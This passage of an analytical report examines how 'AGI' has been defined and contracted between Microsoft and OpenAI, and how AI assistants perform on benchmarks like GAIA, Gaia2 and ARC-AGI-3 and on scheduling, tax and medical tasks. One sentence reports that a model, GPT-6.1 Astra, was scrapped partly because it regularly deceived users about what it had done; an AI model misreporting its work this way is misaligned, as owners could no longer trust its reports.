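In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion to support its work on AGI. OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to be distracted by building a product, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The license would exclude any technology that counted as AGI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract was 36 pages long and defined AGI in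 almost exactly the words of OpenAI's charter.

Lawyers might now have to apply a sentence from a mission statement, and OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in how to read it. Microsoft would lose its rights to whatever came next once AGI was declared, so OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from saying that AGI had not arrived.

OpenAI's other backers also had reason to worry. Fortune (2024) reported that they might get no return from AGI, because OpenAI planned to work out how to pay investors only after it had built AGI safely. The company advised investors in its for-profit arm to think of their investment as something like a donation, since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

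The 2023 agreement added the $100 billion profit threshold. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, that figure was the maximum return for OpenAI's early investors, and AGI still had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold put any declaration of AGI a long way off.

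A profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it gives odd results. An assistant that made a profit of $100 a year from each of 200 million owners would reach $100 billion in five years, whether or not it could learn anything new. If a rival released an equally good assistant before then and the price fell to cost, the profits would disappear and the first assistant would no longer be on course to qualify, though it would be just as intelligent.

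By 2025 the word "AGI" was causing open friction. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* described AGI as a wedge between Microsoft and OpenAI, which was reportedly considering an antitrust suit against Microsoft, its biggest backer.

That October they agreed to let outsiders decide. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, according to Microsoft (2025). Less now depended on the verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if some of them were AGI. But several important things still did:

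- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to sell access to its models through the Azure cloud service, lasted only until AGI.
- Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft didn't say in its announcement who would sit on the panel or how its members would recognize AGI. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

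Microsoft and OpenAI gave up on the idea two months later. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's license would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* read the wording much the same way. Brockman's remark in September confirmed it.

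Two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried to settle what counts as AGI with a description, a profit figure and a panel of experts, then agreed to terms that no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived. This supports the critics who say the word has no workable threshold. It isn't conclusive, because the April deal also gave OpenAI the right to sell its products through other cloud companies, and OpenAI might have given up a usable clause to get that.

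The change also removed the legal consequences of saying that AGI had arrived. A little over four months later, Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era. He may have felt freer to say it, or Astra may have been the first model he thought deserved the label.

### Does the word help raise money?

Toby Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, but told Information Age that it is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he said needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wrote of "enormous incentives" to declare some system AGI, and suggested that part of AI companies' value might rest on promises to build it.

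OpenAI's executives use the word "AGI" when they talk to investors. In March 2026 the company said it had sold about $3 billion of shares to individuals in a funding round that valued it at $852 billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar presented the sale as part of OpenAI's mission, "AGI for the benefit of humanity", because people would share in the profits as well as the technology. Altman published his promise of a personal AGI in June, around the same time as OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares on the stock market (Fortune, 2026).

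The company filed its draft prospectus confidentially, so outsiders couldn't see whether the lawyers had kept the phrase "personal AGI" or what they thought it meant. Companies have to word a prospectus carefully because investors can sue if it is misleading, so a definition there would be more informative than one in a speech.

A company can evidently describe a dramatic future to investors without using the term AGI. Anthropic's prospectus, made public on October 26, 2026, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The warnings on this subject that Nolan quotes refer to Anthropic's "models" and to AI in general, not to AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful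 AI" instead, which he finds more precise.

Critics worry about political support as well as investment. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI tilts many public debates about AI in favor of the companies building it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with a remark from the January 2025 announcement of a huge investment in AI infrastructure, which Altman made alongside President Trump, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank. One speaker said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was "not the goal", because artificial superintelligence would come next. If the promise can shift from AGI to superintelligence, dropping the word AGI wouldn't do much to weaken it.

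### The stock market's response

Investors don't seem to value the word itself. Huang made his declaration on Sunday, September 6, and when trading resumed on Tuesday after a holiday, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, according to Roytburg. They had also slipped by 0.3% after Huang said on Fridman's podcast in March that AGI had been achieved.

Other companies did better. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, rose 2%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria pointed out that the gains went to the companies most dependent on OpenAI. He attributed them to Astra, which had given OpenAI the best model for the first time in about a year. He thought Nvidia was already so large and profitable that traders sold its shares to buy others.

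We can learn very little about the word from these movements. Astra had come out three days before Huang's post, so nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of calling it AGI. Even Nvidia's fall doesn't show that investors disbelieved Huang. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real AGI could push interest rates up, and higher rates make a company's future profits worth less today, so AGI's arrival might lower Nvidia's share price.

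Halperin would look at real interest rates instead, which are rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates, so growth of 10% would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra hardly affected them. Halperin also cited the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. He took this as a sign that new models tended to disappoint the market.

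This is better evidence than a day's share prices, but it concerns growth. Someone could believe that Astra is AGI and agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the economy will take decades to respond. We can't use bond yields to tell whether investors hold that view or think Astra is just a chatbot.

### What the label might do to an assistant's owner

A survey that Halperin helped run found that most people, from the general public to AI researchers, expect AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. The survey didn't measure what people think "AGI" means. Their understanding of the term matters for assistants, because an owner who hears "AGI" and thinks of a reliable human adult may entrust more to the assistant than one who hears a brand name.

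Some older evidence suggests that names affect trust. In 2022 the psychologist Markus Langer and his colleagues published two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, on systems that make or support decisions. They described the systems to different people with different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought the systems were and, in some settings, how much they trusted them. The experiments did not test the term "AGI", and they asked people to judge short descriptions. An assistant's owner sees it succeed and fail every day, and that experience might soon matter more than the name.

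Lawmakers can regulate AI without using the word "AGI". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "general-purpose AI models", which it describes as showing "significant generality" and performing a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The model behind a broad assistant could easily fit that description, and regulators would not have to decide whether it matched a human being.

Consumer protection does not depend on a definition of AGI either. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with DoNotPay, a subscription service that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

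A regulator can investigate whether a "robot lawyer" performs like a real one. A case against a company for calling its assistant AGI would be harder to bring, because American law generally allows puffery, meaning boasts too vague for a sensible buyer to rely on. The vagueness that troubles Johnson would protect the seller. AGI, Inc. takes a much greater legal risk by reporting that its phone assistant completes 97.4% of the tasks in a benchmark than by calling the assistant AGI.

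### A reason to keep a vague word

The main argument against dropping the word is that people need a name for a very large change that may be coming. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, uses "AGI" to describe what might happen if AI could do intellectual work across law, finance, medicine, engineering and the arts. It expects that AGI could greatly increase the labor available for problems such as disease and energy. It regards the effect on jobs and wages as an open question that depends on how quickly AI improves, how quickly people adopt it, and what regulators allow. A government would find it awkward to plan for this change without a word for it, and no company's product name would be suitable.

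Blili-Hamelin and colleagues unintentionally give this reply some support. They cite an argument from earlier research that disagreement over what "privacy" means is useful because it lets the idea adapt as technology changes, and nobody proposes dropping that word. They also accept that strong agreement on one goal may be crucial in some cases, such as the response to climate change. People who think AI could disrupt most jobs within a few years will see it as such a case, while those who expect decades of gradual diffusion won't. Much of the disagreement about the word comes from this difference in forecasts.

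A word that names a subject well may be too vague to trigger a decision. "Old age" works as a chapter heading in a book on pensions, but a pension scheme needs a specific age, such as 67. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote "AGI" into a contract that should have specified a measurable threshold. A government planning for job losses would do better to watch hiring and wages, and one worried about runaway self-improvement would do better to watch how much AI research AI does without people. Those two measures could reach alarming levels years apart.

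The label doesn't help much with decisions about a particular assistant, either. Before someone lets an assistant pay their rent, they need to know how often it pays the wrong amount and whether they would find out in time to fix it.

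## How well assistants handle schedules, money and health

Most definitions of AGI compare a system with a competent adult, so it would help to know whether an assistant can keep a calendar, work out a tax return or judge a symptom as well as such an adult can. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have measured how well AI looks things up and navigates a simulated phone. Evidence on real errands comes mainly from reviewers who tried a new product for a few days, and AI's handling of money has been demonstrated more often than tested. Health has the best experiments, and they show that an AI that does very well by itself can do badly when a person uses it.

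### GAIA and the average person

By 2023, language models were passing professional exams but failing at chores that most people find merely tedious. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a test for "general AI assistants" built around that gap. Each of its 466 questions has one short answer that a program can check.

One of the hardest sample questions starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006, in which one of two astronauts looks much smaller than the other. NASA selects its astronauts in groups. The question asks who in the smaller astronaut's group had spent the least time in space by August 2023, ignoring anyone who never flew, and for how many minutes. An assistant could answer it like this:

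1. Find the picture and work out who the smaller astronaut is.
2. Find out which group he belonged to and list its members.
3. Look up each member's time in space and drop anyone who has none.
4. Convert the shortest time to minutes, and give the surname and the number in the format requested.

The answer is "White; 5876". Edward White spent 5,876 minutes in space, or just over four days. None of the steps requires expertise, but a mistake in any one usually makes the answer wrong, and a nearly correct answer gets no credit.

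People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser) answered 15% correctly. GPT-4 got at most 30% of the easiest questions right and none of the hardest. The people were paid annotators checking one another's questions, and they typically took 6 to 17 minutes per question. GPT-4 had some human help, because the researchers chose its plugins by hand for each question.

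Mialon and colleagues wrote that the arrival of AGI "hinges on" a system being as robust as the average person on questions like these. They also thought a system that solved GAIA would arguably be a "competent" general AI, one level above ChatGPT on the scale that Morris and her co-authors had just published.

AI has now caught up with the annotators. In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a top score of 64.8% on the 165 questions with public answers, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a cost of about $4 a question. On the roughly 300 questions whose answers are secret, the *GAIA Leaderboard* lists a score of 93.36% for a system that CustomGPT.ai submitted on June 3, 2026.

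That is level with people, but not clearly ahead of them. The difference is about four questions, and the leaderboard publishes only each system's best run.

The winning system combined GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a model specialized in mathematics and a small model for coordinating tools. Most of the top entries are similar combinations, according to Steel.dev, which tracks the scores. GPT-5 had scored only 62.8% in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs, with a simpler harness. The two sets of questions differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but much of the improvement must have come from how people combined the models rather than from newer models. Someone who applies the word AGI to the model alone should give GAIA less weight than someone who applies it to the whole product.

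The first claim still holds, because "hinges on" describes something AGI needs, and a system can meet one requirement without meeting the rest. The second looks too generous, because GAIA tests only finding and combining information, a small part of what Morris and colleagues' Competent level requires. Mialon and colleagues left out tasks that change the world, such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, to avoid filling real websites with junk. All the questions are also in English. A high score is good evidence that an assistant can find things out about as dependably as a careful adult, but not that it can be trusted to manage a schedule.

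### A simulated phone that doesn't wait

Two of GAIA's creators later joined a larger team at Meta to test what GAIA had left out. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI control of a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar, contacts, shopping and cabs. Each phone belongs to an invented person and contains that person's messages and appointments.

Time keeps passing while the assistant works, and new messages can arrive before it has finished. A program then checks every action that changed something, such as sending an email or moving an appointment, against a list that a human prepared. The assistant can read any amount without penalty, but it has to make all the required changes, so it fails if it updates only nine contacts out of ten.

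The best model that Froger and colleagues tested was GPT-5, set to think for a long time before acting.

| What the scenario tests | Sample request | GPT-5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Name the city where most of my friends live | 79.6% |
| Carrying out many steps | Add a year to the age of every contact who is 24 or younger | 69.2% |
| Asking when a request is unclear or impossible | Schedule an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. on six days in a row | 51.9% |
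| Adapting to news | Change a property viewing if my friend suggests another time | 40.4% |
| Coping with distractions and broken tools | The same viewing, with random errors and irrelevant events | 35.4% |
| Working through other AI agents | The search for my friends' city, with an agent in place of each app involved | 17.9% |
| Acting on time | Ask my colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one if nobody replies within three minutes | 0.0% |

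GPT-5 averaged 42.1%. Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every task. People took longer than any of the models, partly because they had to use the researchers' interface instead of a normal phone.

GPT-5 scored zero because it thought for so long that it missed its deadlines. When the researchers stopped the clock while it was thinking, it completed 34.4% of the timed tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, which was weaker overall but faster, scored 8.1% with the clock running. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. would count this slowness against a system directly. Under OpenAI's charter, slowness matters only so far as it affects the work, but a cab that arrives after the meeting has started would count as a failure.

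Ordinary people can do these tasks, so the tasks are a good test of Legg's "minimal AGI". GPT-5 fell far short of that standard on Gaia2. But Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has no entry later than September 30, 2025, so it can't be used to judge how GPT-6 Astra would do. Scores on a related skill, operating a desktop computer, rose quickly in the meantime. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had completed 75% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the desktop test that AGI, Inc. uses, compared with about 72% for people.

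### A few days with a dot

The reviewers who tried OpenAI's dots had real calendars, and the assistants did some things that a good human secretary would do.

Shipper (2026) reports in *Vibe Check* that when he was rescheduling a flight, his dot warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting requested in a Slack message he hadn't read yet. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, asked hers only which days she was free for lunch the following week. It listed the free slots and offered to check where her other appointments were, to allow for travel time. It also pointed out that registration for an event in her calendar closed that day. When she asked about a weekend trip to the coast, it compared trains and places to stay and found the booking pages.

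*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports a similar experience from Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer. His dot turned down a radio interview that conflicted with his schedule and answered questions from his bookkeeper. It also helped him complete a form for an insurance broker by finding his lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Nobody had programmed it to combine those sources, so this is also a small piece of evidence for the breadth argument.

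The dots also failed in ways that a good secretary wouldn't. Shipper had frequent trouble with permissions and dropped messages, and his dot often couldn't connect to the browser inside ChatGPT. He and the dot also got confused about which computer it was supposed to use. He used it constantly but considered it too buggy to recommend, and he advised most readers to wait a week or two. At OpenAI's launch event, a presenter asked a dot for an update on user testing. It acknowledged the request, went silent for about ten seconds, and then said it was still checking, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026).

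The reviewers didn't agree on everything. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, thought the requests for permission "felt natural" and came at a sensible pace. His complaints were about design. He could connect his dot to only one Mac at a time, and he couldn't search their very long conversation. OpenAI could remove both limits by changing the harness, without changing the model.

These accounts can't establish an error rate. The testers were technology writers who had the product for only days, and they remembered the striking successes and failures without counting the ordinary ones. Their accounts show that a dot can notice a problem nobody asked it about, but not how often it misses one. Owners would also have trouble counting the misses, since they may see no sign that a dot has overlooked a deadline until the deadline has passed.

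Even small error rates can cause regular failures. If AGI, Inc.'s phone assistant completed real errands at its reported AndroidWorld success rate of 97.4%, an owner who gave it 20 a week would see about one failure every two weeks. The owner might accept that for grocery orders but not for rent payments. Owners also need the assistant to report its failures honestly. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, was much better in this respect, but still tells owners to review consequential work.

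Executive assistant is a paid job, so the charter's test applies. According to these accounts, a dot can do many parts of that job. But employers also expect an assistant to receive all their messages, so Shipper's experience in September wouldn't support the claim that a dot can "outperform" a human assistant.

### Getting someone's mother home

Siegler's joke about getting his mother home from the airport is a better informal test of an assistant than it sounds.

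Booking a car is a relatively easy task for an assistant, and booking a flight is feasible too. Peru reports that AGI, Inc.'s app opened Uber, set a destination and completed the booking at CES, though this was a demonstration and the article is tagged "Partner Content". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy* that Altman called booking plane tickets a "trivial" job for this kind of AI, and Siegler himself had booked a ticket with Meta's Muse.

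But suppose the flight lands 50 minutes late, the mother's phone is nearly dead, and she walks out of the wrong door. The assistant has to track the flight, delay the car, message her before her phone dies, and tell the driver where she is. It also has to judge when to give up and phone her son. Most adults could do this for a relative, so it is among the tasks a minimal AGI should be able to do, though very few people would call it intellectually demanding.

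The sample cab request in Gaia2 closely matches part of this job, because it also involves waiting for people to reply and acting if they don't. GPT-5 failed every scenario of that type. Astra is much better at operating software and may well pass them. A convincing trial would need dozens of real journeys, including some that went wrong, and a human assistant doing the same job for comparison.

### Tax returns and savings accounts

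Impressive examples of assistants handling money are easier to find than measurements of how well they do it. According to Axios, OpenAI says Astra can draft a tax return from a W-2, the form on which US employers report a worker's wages and the tax withheld. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* reports that OpenAI had signed up the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket as a partner when dots reached Britain in December. Both examples suggest what an assistant might do for someone's money, but neither comes with a figure for how often it gets the sums right.

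In July 2025, the tax-software company Column Tax tested leading AI models on a benchmark called TaxCalcBench. It gave them the details of 51 American households with fairly simple taxes and had them work out each federal return. The best model got fewer than a third of the returns right. The models misused the tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes, and misjudged who was eligible for a credit or deduction.

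Column Tax sells software for calculating tax, so it had an interest in showing that language models can't replace it. The models it tested are also more than a year old. An assistant could avoid some of these errors by passing the numbers to a tax program, but it would still have to decide what to enter, such as whether parents can claim a student as a dependent if she lived at home for seven months and earned some money over the summer.

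TaxCalcBench compares models with a perfect return, but the Competent level on Morris and colleagues' scale would compare them with the median tax preparer, who isn't perfect either. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office sent undercover investigators with made-up tax affairs to 19 preparers' offices, and only two calculated the correct refund. The sample was small and the cases were deliberately complicated, so this result can't be compared directly with the models' score of about a third on TaxCalcBench. It does suggest that critics who demand an error-free return are asking for more than many people get from a paid preparer.

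In 2023, the economists Christian Fieberg, Lars Hornuf and David Streich asked GPT-4 to suggest investments for clients with different circumstances. The portfolios broadly reflected how much risk each client could take, and their past performance was similar to that of a professionally managed benchmark. But GPT-4 favored companies in the client's own country and gave little weight to how long the client planned to invest. It may also have learned from its training data which investments had done well, in which case past returns would overstate its ability to choose investments.

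In 2025, the British consumer group Which? put 40 everyday questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools and scored the answers between 55% and 71%. One question was how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, but the allowance for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice on the larger sum without pointing out the error, which could have led someone to break the rules.

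A competent adviser would have noticed the mistake in the question. Spotting such mistakes is a different skill from answering questions correctly, and a benchmark can't measure it if all its questions are accurate. The skill may matter more to an assistant's owner than to a professional, because the owner often doesn't know enough to catch them.

In these results, the models tested fall far short of the charter's threshold for tax preparation. The results are weaker evidence about minimal AGI, since many adults find doing their own taxes too daunting and pay someone else to do them.

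### When patients ask the questions

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the most informative experiment on health. They published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024.

Researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave them short medical scenarios, such as a young man who develops a terrible headache on a night out with friends. Doctors had written ten of these scenarios and agreed on the right answers. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine.

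First, the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant medical condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and worse at working out what was wrong.

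The transcripts help explain the drop from 95% to 34%. Participants often left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the information. The models also gave inconsistent answers. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one got advice to go to the emergency room and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sometimes a model's suggestions included the right condition, but the participant didn't pick it out.

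Healthy volunteers pretending to be ill may describe symptoms less carefully than someone in pain, and a real patient could answer follow-up questions that the script didn't cover. All three models are also obsolete, but a better model wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because these models could already answer correctly in nearly every case.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions that can draw on a user's medical records. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how well it could judge the urgency of a case. They wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine and ran each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. They then compared the 960 responses with doctors' verdicts.

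ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction. But in 52% of the cases doctors considered emergencies, it recommended less urgent care. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, a relative's reassurance made it much more likely to change its recommendation, usually to less urgent care.

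OpenAI objected that people don't normally use the product this way, and there is some support for that. In a partial replication in March 2026, David Fraile Navarro and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia gave five leading models 17 scenarios, some written like exam questions and some as a patient would write them. The natural wording raised accuracy by about six percentage points. Making the models choose from four lettered options seemed to cause many of the mistakes, because some models gave the right advice in their own words and then picked the wrong letter. However, the team tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health.

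These results are consistent with the Oxford experiment, in which natural conversation made things much worse, because different people wrote the messages. The Macquarie researchers wrote theirs and included the facts that mattered, while ordinary people in the Oxford experiment decided what to mention. A model can handle casual language well and still do badly if nobody tells it, for example, that a headache came on in seconds.

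### The model or the person using it?

The chatbots in the Oxford trial were excellent at naming conditions by the first measurement, but a search engine would have been a better choice by the second. Which measurement should count toward AGI is an open question.

There is a good case for judging the model separately from its users, because AGI is supposed to describe what a system can do. Morris and colleagues explicitly separate ability from use. A chess grandmaster is no worse at chess when a friend relays the moves incorrectly. If a score depends on the user, the same assistant could be AGI for a nurse but not for someone without medical training, and its rating could rise because schools started teaching people to describe symptoms.

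In medicine, getting the facts from the patient is part of the job. Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors too, so doctors ask when the pain started and whether it has happened before, and a good one checks that the patient has understood. Much of a triage nurse's skill lies in getting the right information from a frightened person on the phone. A model that needs a complete, well-written case history has only part of the skill the job requires. By the charter's standard, the relevant score is the one a model gets when working with a user. Burnell and colleagues would also count that score, at least in part, because social cognition is among their ten faculties.

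The same applies to money. The person who asked about a £25,000 allowance was mistaken, and the adviser's job was to notice.

A user can also make an assistant look better than it is. The researchers who picked plugins for GPT-4 in 2023 made some of the decisions for it. An owner who reads every draft before it goes out will catch mistakes, so the two together may have an excellent record even if the assistant alone would have a poor one. This matters for any definition that requires autonomy, because the result is partly the owner's work. Testing with users can therefore be more or less strict than testing the assistant alone, depending on whether the users contribute errors or good judgment.

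When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, the simulated patients did considerably better than the real participants. They described their symptoms more fully and understood the replies. A company that tests its health assistant this way would get a high score that might not hold for its customers.

An assistant like a dot could close some of the gap, because it doesn't rely only on what its owner remembers to mention. It can look up a prescription in the owner's email, or see from the calendar that she returned from a tropical country last week. It still has to ask her about symptoms, such as how her stomach feels.

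The Oxford experiment's control group used search engines. A comparison with a trained nurse would help to settle whether the chatbots or the participants were at fault. Suppose the same 1,298 people had typed their symptoms to a nurse who could see only their messages. If the nurse had also conveyed the right condition only a third of the time, the fault would lie mostly with the participants, and the chatbots would have matched a competent professional at a nearly impossible task. If the nurse had succeeded three-quarters of the time, the chatbots would lack an ability that many people have, regardless of the chatbots' medical knowledge.

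## Whether an assistant can learn what it was not built to do

An assistant may be able to book flights, dispute bills and draft tax returns because its developers trained it on thousands of examples of each. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of AGI requires the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. A long list of skills doesn't meet that standard, and an owner can find out whether her assistant does only by asking it for something new.

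François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made the best-known case for putting learning first in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His objection to measuring skill is that developers can buy it. With enough practice data, or enough rules written in advance, they can make a system superb at chess without making it better at anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

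intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Prior knowledge is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning.

Suppose two assistants start with the same knowledge and both learn to use a clinic's unfamiliar booking website without mistakes, one after 10 practice bookings and the other after 1,000. They end up equally skilled, but the quicker learner is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. The enormous look-up table that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent would score poorly on this measure, because all its abilities were built in.

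Sloan, who considers "immediate generality" enough to make a model AGI, mostly agrees with Chollet's paper and points out that it doesn't require a general system to be able to do everything. Someone who just wants a flight booked has no reason to care whether her assistant also has the "eventual generality" of a diligent person. That ability starts to matter when the school changes its payment system, or a new management company with its own unusual forms takes over her building.

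### Games without instructions

Chollet published his paper with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). AI now matches these scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on these puzzles and 95% on a harder second set.

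In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and a list of permitted actions, with no rules and no stated goal. A player might proceed like this:

1. Try an action and see what changes on the grid.
2. Work out which shapes are objects and what each control does to them.
3. Guess what counts as winning, and revise the guess when it turns out to be wrong.
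4. Plan a route to the goal and carry it out.
5. Start the next level, which combines the same mechanics in a harder way.

*Schema* (2026) reports that there are 25 public games, 55 that the foundation uses for its own evaluations, and 55 reserved for a competition. Keeping most of the games secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that actions used to explore count as well as those used to win, so the total reflects how quickly the player learned. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the AI's action count and squares the result, and it gives later levels more weight. If the baseline is 20 actions, an AI that takes 40 gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that takes 200 gets 1%.

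To set the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among the players who completed each level. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so a score of 100% is harder to reach than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI was explaining its own low scores at the time, but the estimate is a reason not to read a score of 63% as "63% of a human".

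Chollet likes to say that the benchmark tests intelligence that is "fluid, not crystallized", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In psychology, fluid intelligence is the ability to handle new problems, and crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge. Language models have a great deal of accumulated knowledge, but the best score on the benchmark's games at launch was 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

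| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | By July | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | By September | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

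ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the score for GPT-5.5, and Faisal (2026) reports the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. Even in the standard harness, the best score rose from half a percent to more than 80% in about nine months.

### Why Astra has several scores

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and keep them for the rest of the game. But when OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

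OpenAI's harness keeps the reasoning and, when the record gets too long, replaces the record with a summary (compaction). On the public games, these two changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

The foundation ran Astra both ways. Its best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098. With OpenAI's settings, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817. It still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", so a decent memory helped more on this test than extra reasoning.

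The standard-harness score is 62.7%, but it has also been reported as 66%. Forlini used the higher figure in her launch story for Fortune, and Chollet gave it in a post, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It is unclear where the 66% came from. The foundation's table lists all six levels of reasoning effort, and its highest standard-harness result is 62.7%. No result in the table is 66%. The foundation's announcement, reproduced in Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 63%. Forlini (2026) also gave 63% a day after the launch, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

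Forlini also noticed that OpenAI had changed Astra's score from 98.6% in the draft announcement to 99.9%. The foundation's table lists both results, 98.6% at maximum effort with OpenAI's settings and 99.9% at the third-highest setting, so OpenAI probably just replaced one genuine result with a better one.

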